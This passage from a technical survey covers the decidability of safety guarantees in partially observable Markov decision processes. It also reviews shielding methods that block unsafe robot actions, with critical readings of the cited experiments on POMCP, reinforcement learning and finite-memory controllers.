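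Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, list as an advantage that such answers are robust to errors in the model's probabilities. The answer is the same whether the sensor is right 90% or 99.9% of the time. But changing 99.9% to 100% reverses the answer, because a single "clear" reading then removes the hazard from the support. A designer who rounds a small error probability down to zero can therefore make a forbidden crossing certain to be safe in the model.

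The drawback of working with supports is that a model with n states can have as many as 2ⁿ − 1 of them, one for each non-empty set of states. Suppose a spill is in one of n cells and a perfect camera can check one cell at a time. Until the robot finds the spill, the support is the set of unchecked cells, which can be any non-empty set. Ten cells give 1,023 supports, and thirty give over a billion. The number can be much smaller if the problem has structure. Five corridors that may each be clear or hazardous have 32 joint states and over four billion sets of states. But if the robot checks the corridors one at a time with a perfect sensor, each corridor is known to be clear, known to be hazardous or still unknown, so only 3⁵ = 243 supports occur.

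### Why risk thresholds are undecidable

For most of the other guarantees, the exact belief matters. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They extended the result to infinite-horizon POMDPs with discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, and to POMDPs in which the robot must avoid certain states. The longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), applies the result to problems where both the number of steps is infinite or has no fixed bound, and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

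The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which correspond to robots without sensors. Such a robot's plan is just a sequence of actions. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, shows how the probabilities of a few hidden states can encode the Post correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, such as (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), the task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined together, spell the same string as their second words. In this example, the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both sides spell 101110011. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists.

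In Rote's construction, each action adds one pair to the two strings. After recoding the letters as digits, the construction represents the strings v and w as the decimal fractions 0.v and 0.w and computes

−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|) / 99,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This expression is positive exactly when the strings are equal. Further steps convert it into a success probability that exceeds 1/7 exactly when the sequence solves the puzzle. An algorithm that could decide whether any plan exceeds 1/7 would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem. Seven states are enough, even if the transition probabilities are fixed and only the starting belief varies, so a small model offers no protection.

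### When an approximate answer is possible

The positive term in Rote's expression shrinks a hundredfold with every added digit, and for avoidance, only such extremely close cases are undecidable. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe forever, to any accuracy, in every finite POMDP. The threshold question stays undecidable because the best probability may equal the threshold exactly, and no approximation can confirm that.

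Belief supports help explain why the approximation works. The best probability of staying safe for m steps is an upper bound on the best probability of staying safe for ever, and it falls as m grows. For a lower bound, suppose that almost all of the belief lies on a winning support. The robot can then switch to the almost surely safe policy for that support, and its probability of failing is at most the small remainder of the belief. If the belief is not close to a winning support, every policy has at least some fixed probability of failing within the next 2ⁿ steps. Few runs survive many such stretches, so after enough steps nearly every surviving run has reached a belief close to a winning support, and the two bounds converge. The argument requires far too many steps for practical use.

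The best probability of reaching a goal is harder to compute. The best probability of reaching it within m steps rises with m and gives a lower bound on the best probability with no step limit. There is no matching upper bound, because a much longer plan may do much better. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can approximate the probability with no step limit in every POMDP, even to within 1/3. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a similar result for robots without sensors. Even if it is guaranteed that either some plan succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99 or no plan succeeds with a probability above 0.01, it is undecidable which of the two holds. These limits also apply to reach-avoid specifications, which become reachability problems if every run ends at its first unsafe state.

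Discounted costs are easier to approximate because costs many steps ahead hardly count. With γ = 0.95, a planner can ignore a first failure after step 100 with an error of less than 0.006. For the same reason, a constraint on expected discounted cost is a weak safety guarantee.

If the number of steps is fixed, the problem is decidable, since a planner can in principle compare all possible plans. Fijalkow and colleagues credit Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) with the proof that deciding whether a policy achieves a given total reward is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A mission limit fits this form if the first failure has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Real missions end when the battery is empty, if not sooner, so in practice the size of the search is usually a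 more serious obstacle than undecidability.

### Results for each kind of requirement

The infinite-horizon results require two more terms. A requirement is limit-sure if, for every probability below one, some policy meets it with at least that probability. Suppose exactly one of two corridors is hazardous and there is no detour. By looking for long enough, the robot can bring its chance of reaching the goal unharmed arbitrarily close to one, but never to one exactly, so the task is limit-sure but not almost-sure. A requirement is positive if some policy meets it with a probability above zero.

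Chatterjee and colleagues collected the known results for policies with unlimited memory. In the table, "exponential" means EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve such a problem in time exponential in the size of the model, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

| Requirement | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Given threshold | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | exponential | exponential | undecidable | exponential |
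| Reaching a goal | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | polynomial |
| Recurrence | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Persistence | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | exponential |
| All of LTL | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Checking whether a robot has any chance of reaching a goal is easy, because random actions will reach it with positive probability whenever some path leads there. But Christel Baier, Nathalie Bertrand and Marcus Größer proved in 2008 that the same question is undecidable for recurrence, which means visiting a place infinitely often. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a robot can achieve persistence almost surely.

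Persistence is difficult because a robot may need unlimited memory to achieve it. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give an example that can be adapted to the corridor. Suppose the robot makes its trip every day, the corridor is hazardous with probability 0.1 each day, and the robot survives its accidents. It has to cross infinitely often but may enter the hazard only finitely often. On day n, it looks until it has n more readings of one kind than of the other, then crosses or takes the detour accordingly. Its risk when it crosses on day n is 1/(1 + 9ⁿ⁺¹). Over all days, these risks add up to less than 0.014, so with probability one the robot has only finitely many accidents. A robot with finite memory cannot keep increasing the lead it requires, so if it crosses infinitely often, it also has infinitely many accidents.

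Real controllers have finite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that restricting policies to finite memory makes the almost-sure and positive questions decidable and EXPTIME-complete for every LTL formula. The limit-sure and threshold questions remain undecidable.

Remembering the current support is not always enough. In one example, six states produce the same observation and all six always remain possible, so the support never changes. The robot must eventually stop visiting two of the states, Y and Y′. Alternating actions a and b keeps it moving between X and X′ or between Z and Z′, provided it starts at the right point in the sequence. If it starts at the wrong point, it passes through Y or Y′, and each time it has an even chance of moving to a state where the rest of the sequence avoids them. Alternating therefore succeeds with probability one. A robot that chooses from the support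 alone can only repeat one action or mix the two at random, so it visits Y and Y′ for ever. Alternating needs only one extra bit of memory, but the general upper bound for persistence in a model with ten states is 2⁶⁰ memory states.

These results show that Zhou and colleagues are right about recurrence when they state that almost-sure satisfaction is the only property that can be certified. Almost-sure persistence, however, is also undecidable. Their planner translates every formula into a recurrence condition, using an automaton that must guess when the last violation has happened. For the robot that crosses daily, another accident is always possible, so any guess could be wrong. The planner could not certify this robot, which meets its specification with probability one.

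### POMDPs that reveal their state

Several of these problems become decidable if the robot learns its exact state from time to time. Belly and colleagues define two versions of this condition. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability one. An example is a system that keeps resetting itself and clearly signals each reset. A charging station that the robot always recognises is not enough if the robot may choose never to return to it. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the new state with certainty.

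In strongly revealing POMDPs, deciding whether a policy can satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. In weakly revealing POMDPs, the problem is also EXPTIME-complete for recurrence and for persistence, but it is undecidable for some combinations of the two. The decidable cases can be solved using only the belief's support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability. Without revelations, the same support can recur forever while the probability of one of its states tends to zero, so the support can be a misleading guide to which states the robot will visit. Revelations stop information loss from building up indefinitely, but they can be far apart. Belly and colleagues construct a weakly revealing model with n + 2 states in which the first revelation takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

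They also tested their exact algorithm on a revealing version of the tiger problem, in which listening occasionally identifies the tiger's door with certainty. In 500 simulations, policies from three standard reinforcement-learning methods performed worse. Those methods were trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could achieve.

Revelations also make thresholds manageable. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that in strongly revealing POMDPs, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of satisfying any LTL formula. Limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide, and an optimal policy always exists. The proof reduces the task to reaching a state that the robot knows for certain and from which it can satisfy the formula almost surely. A long enough finite horizon then gives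 a good approximation. For long-run averages, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the "maximum safe value", where "safe" means that the belief support stays within a chosen set of supports. That set may be unrelated to avoiding harm.

The assumption can change the right answer as well as the difficulty of finding it. If each look down the corridor had a 1% chance of giving a reading that is guaranteed to be correct, almost-sure safety would allow the robot to wait for a guaranteed "clear" and then cross. The wait would take 100 looks on average, at a cost of 1 each, when the detour costs only 10. If the real sensor never gives guaranteed readings, a plan based on this assumption would be invalid.

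Belly and colleagues suggest avoiding this danger by taking any POMDP and adding a small chance of revealing the state at every step. The extra information can only help, so if no almost-sure policy exists in the modified model, none exists in the original. A designer can first test the requirement under full observability, which is faster and takes polynomial time, then try the revealing version if the first test finds a policy. Both tests can only show that a requirement is impossible.

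Fijalkow and colleagues obtain a positive result for a different class of POMDPs, which they call posterior-deterministic. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once a robot knows its state, it therefore always knows it, and the support never grows. The tiger problem and the corridor do not reveal their hidden states, but both belong to this class because the tiger and the hazard stay the same while the agent gathers information. For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any accuracy, and hence the best reach-avoid probability. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, though nobody has shown that this much time is necessary. A robot whose wheels may slip falls outside the class unless its sensors show whether they did.

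The results for revealing POMDPs assume a known, finite-state model and error-free revelations. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *REBA* that robots with continuous states and particle beliefs have neither. Their planner treats a belief as revealed when it is concentrated enough and the latest observation has added enough information. In patrol and navigation tests, it improved on the best existing methods by 17% to 47% on the main measures. The accompanying theorem bounds the spread of the true belief with high probability, given enough particles, but does not specify how many are needed. A concentrated belief can still assign some probability to an unsafe state, so the almost-sure guarantees of the exact theory do not carry over to the planner's approximate revelations.

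## Blocking unsafe actions with shields

A shield removes the actions that could break a specification and leaves the choice among the rest to the planner. For almost-sure requirements, it uses a winning region, a set of belief supports. For each support in the region, some policy meets the specification with probability one. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result, whatever the robot observes, is also in the region. At the fork, the shield permits both looking and taking the detour but always blocks the corridor, because the support always includes the hazard.

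Applying this rule during operation takes little time. Computing the region beforehand is harder, because there can be so many supports.

### Computing a winning region

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, compute winning regions for reach-avoid specifications without listing all the supports. Their method extends *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), which searches for a single memoryless policy, meaning one that chooses from the latest observation alone. The search takes the form of a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints. One group of variables records which actions the policy may take after each observation. Another records which states the robot could reach under the policy. The main constraints are:

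- After every observation, the policy has at least one action to take.
- If the robot can reach a state and the policy may take some action there, the robot can also reach every state to which that action could lead.
- The robot cannot reach any unsafe state.
- Every reachable state has a rank, and the goal has the lowest. From every other reachable state, some action of the policy has a chance of leading to a state of lower rank.

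The ranks ensure that a path to the goal exists from every state the robot might be in. Because the model is finite, the robot's chance of following such a path never falls below some fixed positive value, so it reaches the goal with probability one.

A solution yields winning supports directly. In this formulation, each state produces exactly one observation (a noisy sensor's reading can be made part of the state). The reachable states that produce the same observation form a winning support, because the same policy succeeds from all of them and the robot doesn't need to know which one it is in.

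Memoryless policies are often too limited. For example, suppose a maze has a corridor of five cells, with two-cell legs hanging from its left end, middle and right end. The goal is at the bottom of the middle leg, and there are traps at the bottom of the other two. The robot sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so the upper cells of the three legs look the same. In the upper cell of the left or right leg, the robot must go north. Later, in the upper cell of the middle leg, it must go south. No memoryless policy can do both.

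However, a memoryless policy exists from the two ends of the corridor. The robot goes to the middle and then south. Junges and colleagues store this policy as a "shortcut", an extra action that counts as success wherever the stored policy wins and as failure everywhere else. A second search then finds a policy for the two outer legs, which is to go north and take the shortcut.

The full algorithm repeats this step. Each time, the solver searches for a policy that wins from at least one support outside the current region, and the algorithm adds any new winning supports to the region. It stops when the solver finds nothing more. Every intermediate region is valid, so a designer who runs out of time can use the latest one. The algorithm needs to store only the largest winning supports, because any non-empty subset of a winning support also wins. It may miss supports from which the robot needs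 more memory than shortcuts provide.

Junges and colleagues tested the method on 12 grid-world problems with 37 to 13,021 states, using one laptop core and a 15-minute limit, and it finished on all of them. In one problem, a rover must find out which rocks are valuable. The model has 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports, nearly all of them winning, and the computation took 753 seconds and 13,650 solver calls. The earlier method, with two memory states and paths of at most 30 steps, finished on only four of the 12 problems. An exact method, which is certain to find the largest possible region, finished on three. Junges and colleagues report that their regions were as large as possible, but the exact method could have confirmed this only on those three.

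Finding one policy that wins from the starting position is faster than computing the full region, but it leaves the planner less freedom. In a problem where the robot must keep away from patrols, finding the first policy took 40 seconds and covered 7 × 10¹⁰ supports, while computing the full region took 745 seconds and covered 3 × 10¹⁷.

### Why the region must be productive

Suppose the fork has no detour. The robot can safely look down the corridor forever, so it always has an action that keeps it in the same support. Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has an action that is certain to lead to a support in the region. A shield based on such a region keeps the robot safe but may let it enter a harmless room with no exit.

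A region is productive if, in addition, every support in it has a finite path to the goal on which each action is certain to keep the support inside the region. The support at the fork belongs to a productive region if the detour exists but not otherwise, because the only other way to the goal leads through a possible hazard.

Productivity guarantees only that the robot can always still finish. At a fork with a detour, the shield permits another look every time, so the robot could keep looking forever. Junges and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy is fair, meaning that it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. They prove that every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability one. A policy that chooses at random among the permitted actions is fair, and so are most reinforcement-learning policies while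 they explore.

POMCP is not fair in this sense, because it always executes the action with the highest estimated value. Sheng and colleagues, who put these shields around POMCP, write that staying in a productive region guarantees the whole reach-avoid specification. But for a planner that chooses actions this way, the theorem supports only the claim that the robot avoids unsafe states. Whether it reaches the goal depends on the rewards and on how well the planner estimates them.

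### A shield around POMCP

Sheng and colleagues illustrate their method on the 6-by-6 grid world from the first section, where one move in five takes the robot two cells instead of one. The robot starts at g₁₁ and must reach g₆₆ while avoiding obstacles at g₁₅, g₂₁, g₃₄ and g₆₂, where gᵢⱼ is the cell in row i and column j. After one move east, the support is {g₁₂, g₁₃}. A second move east leads from g₁₂ to g₁₃ or g₁₄, and from g₁₃ to g₁₄ or the obstacle at g₁₅. If the sensor readings have not changed the odds, the risk of hitting the obstacle is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The shield blocks the move because no winning support contains g₁₅.

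The shield effectively blocks the whole upper route. The robot starts in a 3-by-3 room with two doors, one leading east to g₁₄ and the other south to g₄₁. From g₁₄, a move east can hit g₁₅ and a move south can slide into g₃₄, so no onward move is certain to be safe, and the robot has to leave by the southern door.

The shield can act at two points in POMCP's search. With root pruning, the planner checks each action once, before it starts searching. It passes every particle through the simulator, groups the resulting states by observation, and removes the action if any group lies outside the winning region. The search then runs without further checks, so simulated robots can later take actions that the shield would forbid the real robot. From g₁₁, the planner rates the route past g₁₅ highly because many simulated robots get through with at most a small penalty. The real robot heads that way,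 and the shield then blocks its next move.

The alternative is to check every action during simulation. Whenever a simulated action produces a new state, the planner adds the state to the particle set at that point in the tree and checks whether the enlarged set is in the winning region. If not, the planner removes the action there. The value estimates then come increasingly from futures the shield would permit.

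### One shield for the building or one per room

Computing the winning region for a whole building may take too long, so Sheng and colleagues also compute one region per room. They start with the room that contains the goal. Entry cells from which the robot can win in that room become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the algorithm works outwards until nothing changes. Each computation involves only one room and the cells just outside its doors.

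The combined region is valid but can be smaller than the central one. In a second grid, the obstacles include g₁₆ and g₂₄, and the robot is at g₁₄, just inside the upper-right room. Moving east could take it to g₁₆, and moving south would probably take it to g₂₄, but it can go back west into the first room. From g₁₃, a move east overshoots to g₁₅ one time in five, and the robot can continue safely from g₁₅. If it lands on g₁₄ instead, it goes back and tries again. If we ignore sensor noise, the robot eventually reaches g₁₅ with probability one, so the central region includes g₁₄.

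The per-room method excludes g₁₄ because the upper-right room by itself has no safe way on from there. Only g₁₅ then counts as a successful exit from the first room. A robot at g₁₂ or g₁₃ cannot be sure of avoiding g₁₄, so those cells fail too. The method misses any plan that may have to pass back and forth through a door.

### Results with POMCP

Sheng and colleagues tested three kinds of grid world. In "obstacle", a robot must avoid fixed obstacles. In "refuel", it must also avoid running out of energy, and in "rocks" it must not collect dangerous rocks. The robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target, −1 for each move and −3 for recharging. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per step and started with 10,000 particles. The table gives average returns over ten runs, and its "unsafe" column gives the average number of visits to unsafe states without a shield; there were no such visits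 with one.

| Problem | States | No shield | Unsafe | Central, root | Central, simulation | Per room, root | Per room, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 974.0 | 1.9 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | 861.4 | 20.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 741.9 | 40.0 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | −199.0 | 192.1 | time-out | time-out | −248.4 | 933.6 |
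| Rocks(6,3) | 4,157 | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | time-out | time-out | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | time-out | time-out | −119.0 | 540.4 |

The first number in brackets is the width of the grid, and the second is the battery capacity or the number of rocks. A time-out means the winning region took more than an hour to compute. The number of states is a poor predictor of time-outs, since the central method timed out on a refuelling problem with 1,081 states but succeeded on a rock problem with 4,157.

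The largest difference is between root pruning and checks during simulation. On Refuel(9,6), root pruning scored −261.6 and checks during simulation scored 904.5, although both used the same winning region. A robot that made about 170 moves, recharged about 30 times and never reached the target would score roughly −260. With root pruning, the robot probably kept setting out on routes that the shield then blocked, and went back to recharge. Productivity alone cannot prevent this when the planner is not fair.

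Checks during simulation often produced a higher return than POMCP without a shield, most clearly in the refuelling problems, where an unshielded robot can strand itself and lose the reward for the target. In the table, the return fell slightly on Obstacle(9) and from 1,008.0 to 540.4 on Rocks(9,6). Since the target is worth 1,000, the shielded robot in Rocks(9,6) probably failed to reach it in about half of the runs. The shields did not slow planning much. A step took 0.12 to 1.41 seconds with a shield and 0.09 to 1.54 seconds without one.

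The absence of unsafe visits is limited evidence of safety. Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26% per run. Even the 300 runs across all 30 shielded settings rule out only an average failure rate above 1%. The comparison with unshielded POMCP also favors the shields, because that planner was penalized only 5 for a collision and 20 for a bad rock. The case for the shields therefore rests mainly on the proof, which assumes that the planner looks up the right support.

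### What the particles miss

If POMCP's particles miss a possible state, the shield looks up a smaller support than the true one. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the only error this can cause is that the shield permits an action it should block.

The chance of such an error is easy to calculate. If the belief gives a state probability p and the planner draws N particles independently, all of them miss the state with probability

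(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np).

With 10,000 particles and p = 0.0001, the chance that no particle contains the hazard is 37%. Reducing it to 1% would require about 46,000 particles. At the fork, each "clear" reading makes the hazard about nine times less likely, so the planner needs about nine times as many particles to keep this chance the same. With 10,000 fresh particles, the shield would wrongly permit the corridor 22% of the time after three "clear" readings and 84% of the time after four.

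These errors matter less than their frequency suggests, because the robot is harmed only if it is in the hazardous state and the particles miss that state. The probability of both is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is largest when p is about 1/N and never exceeds roughly 1/(eN). With 10,000 particles, a single rare state adds at most 0.000037 to the risk of one decision, and at most 0.7% over 200 decisions. That may be acceptable, but a model with a thousand such states could have up to a thousand times the risk. The calculation assumes fresh draws from the correct belief, but once a state drops out of POMCP's filtered particles, it tends to stay out.

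Sampling can also miss a rare outcome. Suppose the robot is in a certain state with probability 0.001, and an action taken there leads to harm with probability 0.01. The harmful outcome then occurs, on average, once in 100,000 simulations of that action. Even if all 40,000 simulations began with the action, there would be a 67% chance that none of them included the outcome.

Sheng and colleagues warn that root pruning can miss states and say that safety requires enough particles. They omit this caveat for checks during simulation, which depend even more on sampling, and conclude that the resulting policy is safe. A planner can avoid the problem by keeping the exact support alongside its particles, since updating the support requires only information already needed to compute the winning region.

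### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. Without outside help, it has to take a dangerous action at least once to learn that the action is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prevent this by restricting the agent to actions a shield permits. Their shield tracks the exact support, so it does not depend on particles.

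The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The model must include every transition that can really occur. For avoidance alone, it may also include transitions that never occur, because they only make the shield stricter. For reach-avoid specifications, these extra transitions are harmful because they may add a path to the goal that doesn't exist in reality.

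Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six of the grid worlds from the winning-region experiments, with models of 37 to 5,976 states. Computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds. They trained agents with five standard algorithms but report violations only for REINFORCE, over 5,000 training episodes. The violation figures are averages over the six problems, and each episode can contain at most one violation.

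| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. In the last two settings, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When Carr and colleagues then removed the shield abruptly, violations became common, which suggests that the agent had relied on the shield instead of learning to avoid the dangerous actions itself. When they gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the agent occasionally experienced the penalties and learned from them. This method gives up the shield's guarantee, so it suits tasks where a few violations are tolerable.

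Shields can also speed up learning when the only large reward is at the goal. In the obstacle problem, an agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, random actions brought it to the goal after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from. Even when an unshielded agent received the support and the list of permitted actions along with its observation, it performed far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

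Shielding helped little in a problem where a robot must escape from a faster one. The shield mostly blocked actions with a very low probability of collision, so an unshielded agent that took them seldom collided. The goal was also hard to find. An agent acting at random reached it in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in 8% with one. In a refuelling problem with very short episodes, the shield lowered the return. The unshielded agent often reached the goal within 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

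### Composing local shields

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) extends shielded learning to larger models by dividing the model into parts, much like the rooms in the POMCP experiments. Each part includes the states just outside its border, where its computation ends. During operation, the method splits the current support among the parts and allows only the actions that every local shield permits.

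For grids with fixed hazards, the method used the four quadrants as parts. For problems with a second robot, it used 16 parts, one for each combination of the two robots' quadrants. The table compares computing times in seconds, and a time-out means more than 100,000 seconds.

| Problem | States | One shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
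| Obstacle(20) | 401 | time-out | 1,605 |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | time-out | 860 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | time-out | 1,609 |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | time-out | 4,601 |

The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in environment size. But in this table, the largest model that local shields could handle is 1.6 to 5 times the size of the largest that a single shield could handle. Another problem, Evade(16,2), had too many states to count, so its size cannot support a precise claim.

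Agents with local shields committed no violations. They completed 75% of runs successfully during learning and 95% afterwards. The corresponding rates were 90% and 95% with a single shield, and 25% and 40% without one. The unshielded agent's violation counts, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2022 paper. The counts were probably carried over, because that paper averaged over six problems and this one describes four.

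The accompanying theorem proves that no permitted sequence of actions enters an unsafe state, but not that a permitted action always exists. Suppose that two cells on either side of a border look the same, and that the only safe move is left in one and right in the other. If the robot might be in either, the two local shields permit no action in common and the robot is stuck. The algorithm also counts any exit into a suitable neighbouring part as success, without checking that the robot can continue safely from the cell it enters. The per-room method of Sheng and colleagues does make this check, which is why it rejected g₁₄.

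### Shields around other planners

A shield needs only the proposed action and the current support, so it can check actions from any source, including a language model that writes plans for a robot. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on 1,044 difficult planning tasks. The model that was best at planning failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous plan for about 28%. The tasks are fully observable, with a known initial state and deterministic actions, so the results do not show how such planners handle hidden hazards.

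Shielding a language model this way would still require a finite model of the robot's surroundings and a list of unsafe states. Writing that list could be the hardest part in a home, where the danger may be a knife left near a child. A region computed in advance applies to only one layout, so planners that work among people have to rebuild their shields as the people move.

### Rules learned from past behaviour

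Shields based on supports treat a hazard with probability 0.0001 like one with probability 0.5, which can make them too strict to use. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) came to this view in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* after testing such a shield on four problems, including one in which an aircraft taxis by camera. A similar problem arises with several robots. The more conservative shield in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) often forces each robot to stay where it is.

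A less strict approach blocks actions according to the probabilities in the belief. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) let an expert write rules without setting the thresholds. For the tiger problem, one rule is "open the right door when the probability that the treasure is there is at least x". The expert can add firm conditions, for example that x must exceed 0.9 and must be the same for both doors.

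A solver then fits the thresholds to records of what POMCP did in earlier runs. At every recorded step, the rule for an action should hold if POMCP took that action and fail if it did not. Because the records can contain mistakes, there may be no thresholds that fit every step, so the solver minimizes the number of steps that don't fit while respecting the expert's conditions. During operation, the shield removes actions that break the rules from the root of the search tree. If no actions are left, it uses a default action such as listening.

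Mazzi and colleagues tested whether this could correct a badly configured planner. They set POMCP's exploration constant too low, which makes the planner settle on an action before trying the others enough. The correct constant for the tiger problem is 110.

| Exploration constant | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 |
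| 80 | 3.593 | 3.702 | 4 |
| 60 | 3.088 | 3.702 | 121 |
| 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 |

The shield restored the correct planner's return in every case, even though the solver had fitted each set of thresholds to records from the faulty planner. This test is favourable to the shield because three simple rules describe the whole optimal policy.

In a second problem, a robot drives along a route and chooses its speed without knowing how cluttered each segment is. The shield had a rule only for the highest speed. With the correct constant, the shield changed 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the return from 24.7 to 26.0, because it caught rare cases in which POMCP's simulations had underestimated the risk. With the lowest constant, it changed 171 decisions, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With that constant, the planner also made many mistakes at lower speeds, which the rule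 did not cover.

These experiments measured return and did not count collisions separately. The method provides no formal safety guarantee. It resembles a decision limit, except that the limit comes partly from the planner's past behaviour. The method also depends on the particles giving accurate probabilities.

A tolerance weakens the limit further. The shield also accepts a belief that breaks the rule if it is close to one of 1,000 sample beliefs that satisfy it. Close means a Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.10. If the threshold is 0.90 and a sample lies exactly on it, the shield accepts any probability above about 0.80. After a single reading in the tiger problem, the more likely door hides the treasure with probability 0.85. The agent could therefore open it with a 15% chance of meeting the tiger, although the expert asked for at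 most 10%.

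## Policies that maximise the chance of meeting a temporal-logic specification

A shield cannot help a robot that has no certain way to succeed. In the earlier example, exactly one of two corridors is hazardous and both possibilities always stay in the belief support, so a shield would block both corridors and the robot would never reach its goal. The designer can still look for the policy most likely to satisfy the specification. Since no algorithm can compute the highest achievable probability for every POMDP, practical methods limit the robot's memory, accept only some formulas or compute only a bound on that probability.

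### Controllers with limited memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states and does not track a belief. At each step, it uses its memory state and the latest observation to choose an action and its next memory state, possibly at random. Sharan (2014), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments*, developed algorithms that search for such controllers.

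Once the controller is fixed, the robot has no choices left. The product POMDP and the controller together form a finite Markov chain, in which each state combines a robot state, an automaton state and a memory state. Every run of such a chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and keeps visiting. With a Rabin automaton, a class is good if it includes states that must recur and none that may occur only finitely often. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability p(x) of ending in a good class from the starting state x. It follows from the linear equations

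p(x) = Σᵧ P(x, y) p(y),

where P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y, and p is 1 in good classes and 0 in all others. Sharan derives the gradient of this probability with respect to the controller's parameters, and uses it to improve the controller step by step.

In the two-corridor example, more memory makes the robot more likely to succeed. Suppose that either corridor is equally likely to be the hazardous one, and that each look identifies it correctly 90% of the time. With one memory state, the robot can act only on its latest reading, so it succeeds with probability 0.9. With three, it can record which corridor, if either, is ahead by one reading. If it enters a corridor when that lead reaches two, it succeeds with probability 81/82, or 0.988. Random choices can raise this further without extra memory. If the robot enters with probability only 0.1 when a reading would bring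 the lead to two, and otherwise leaves its memory unchanged, it waits on average for a longer run of agreeing readings and succeeds with probability 0.997. For any fixed number of memory states, the probability of success still has an upper limit below one, whereas a robot that tracks its belief can get arbitrarily close to one.

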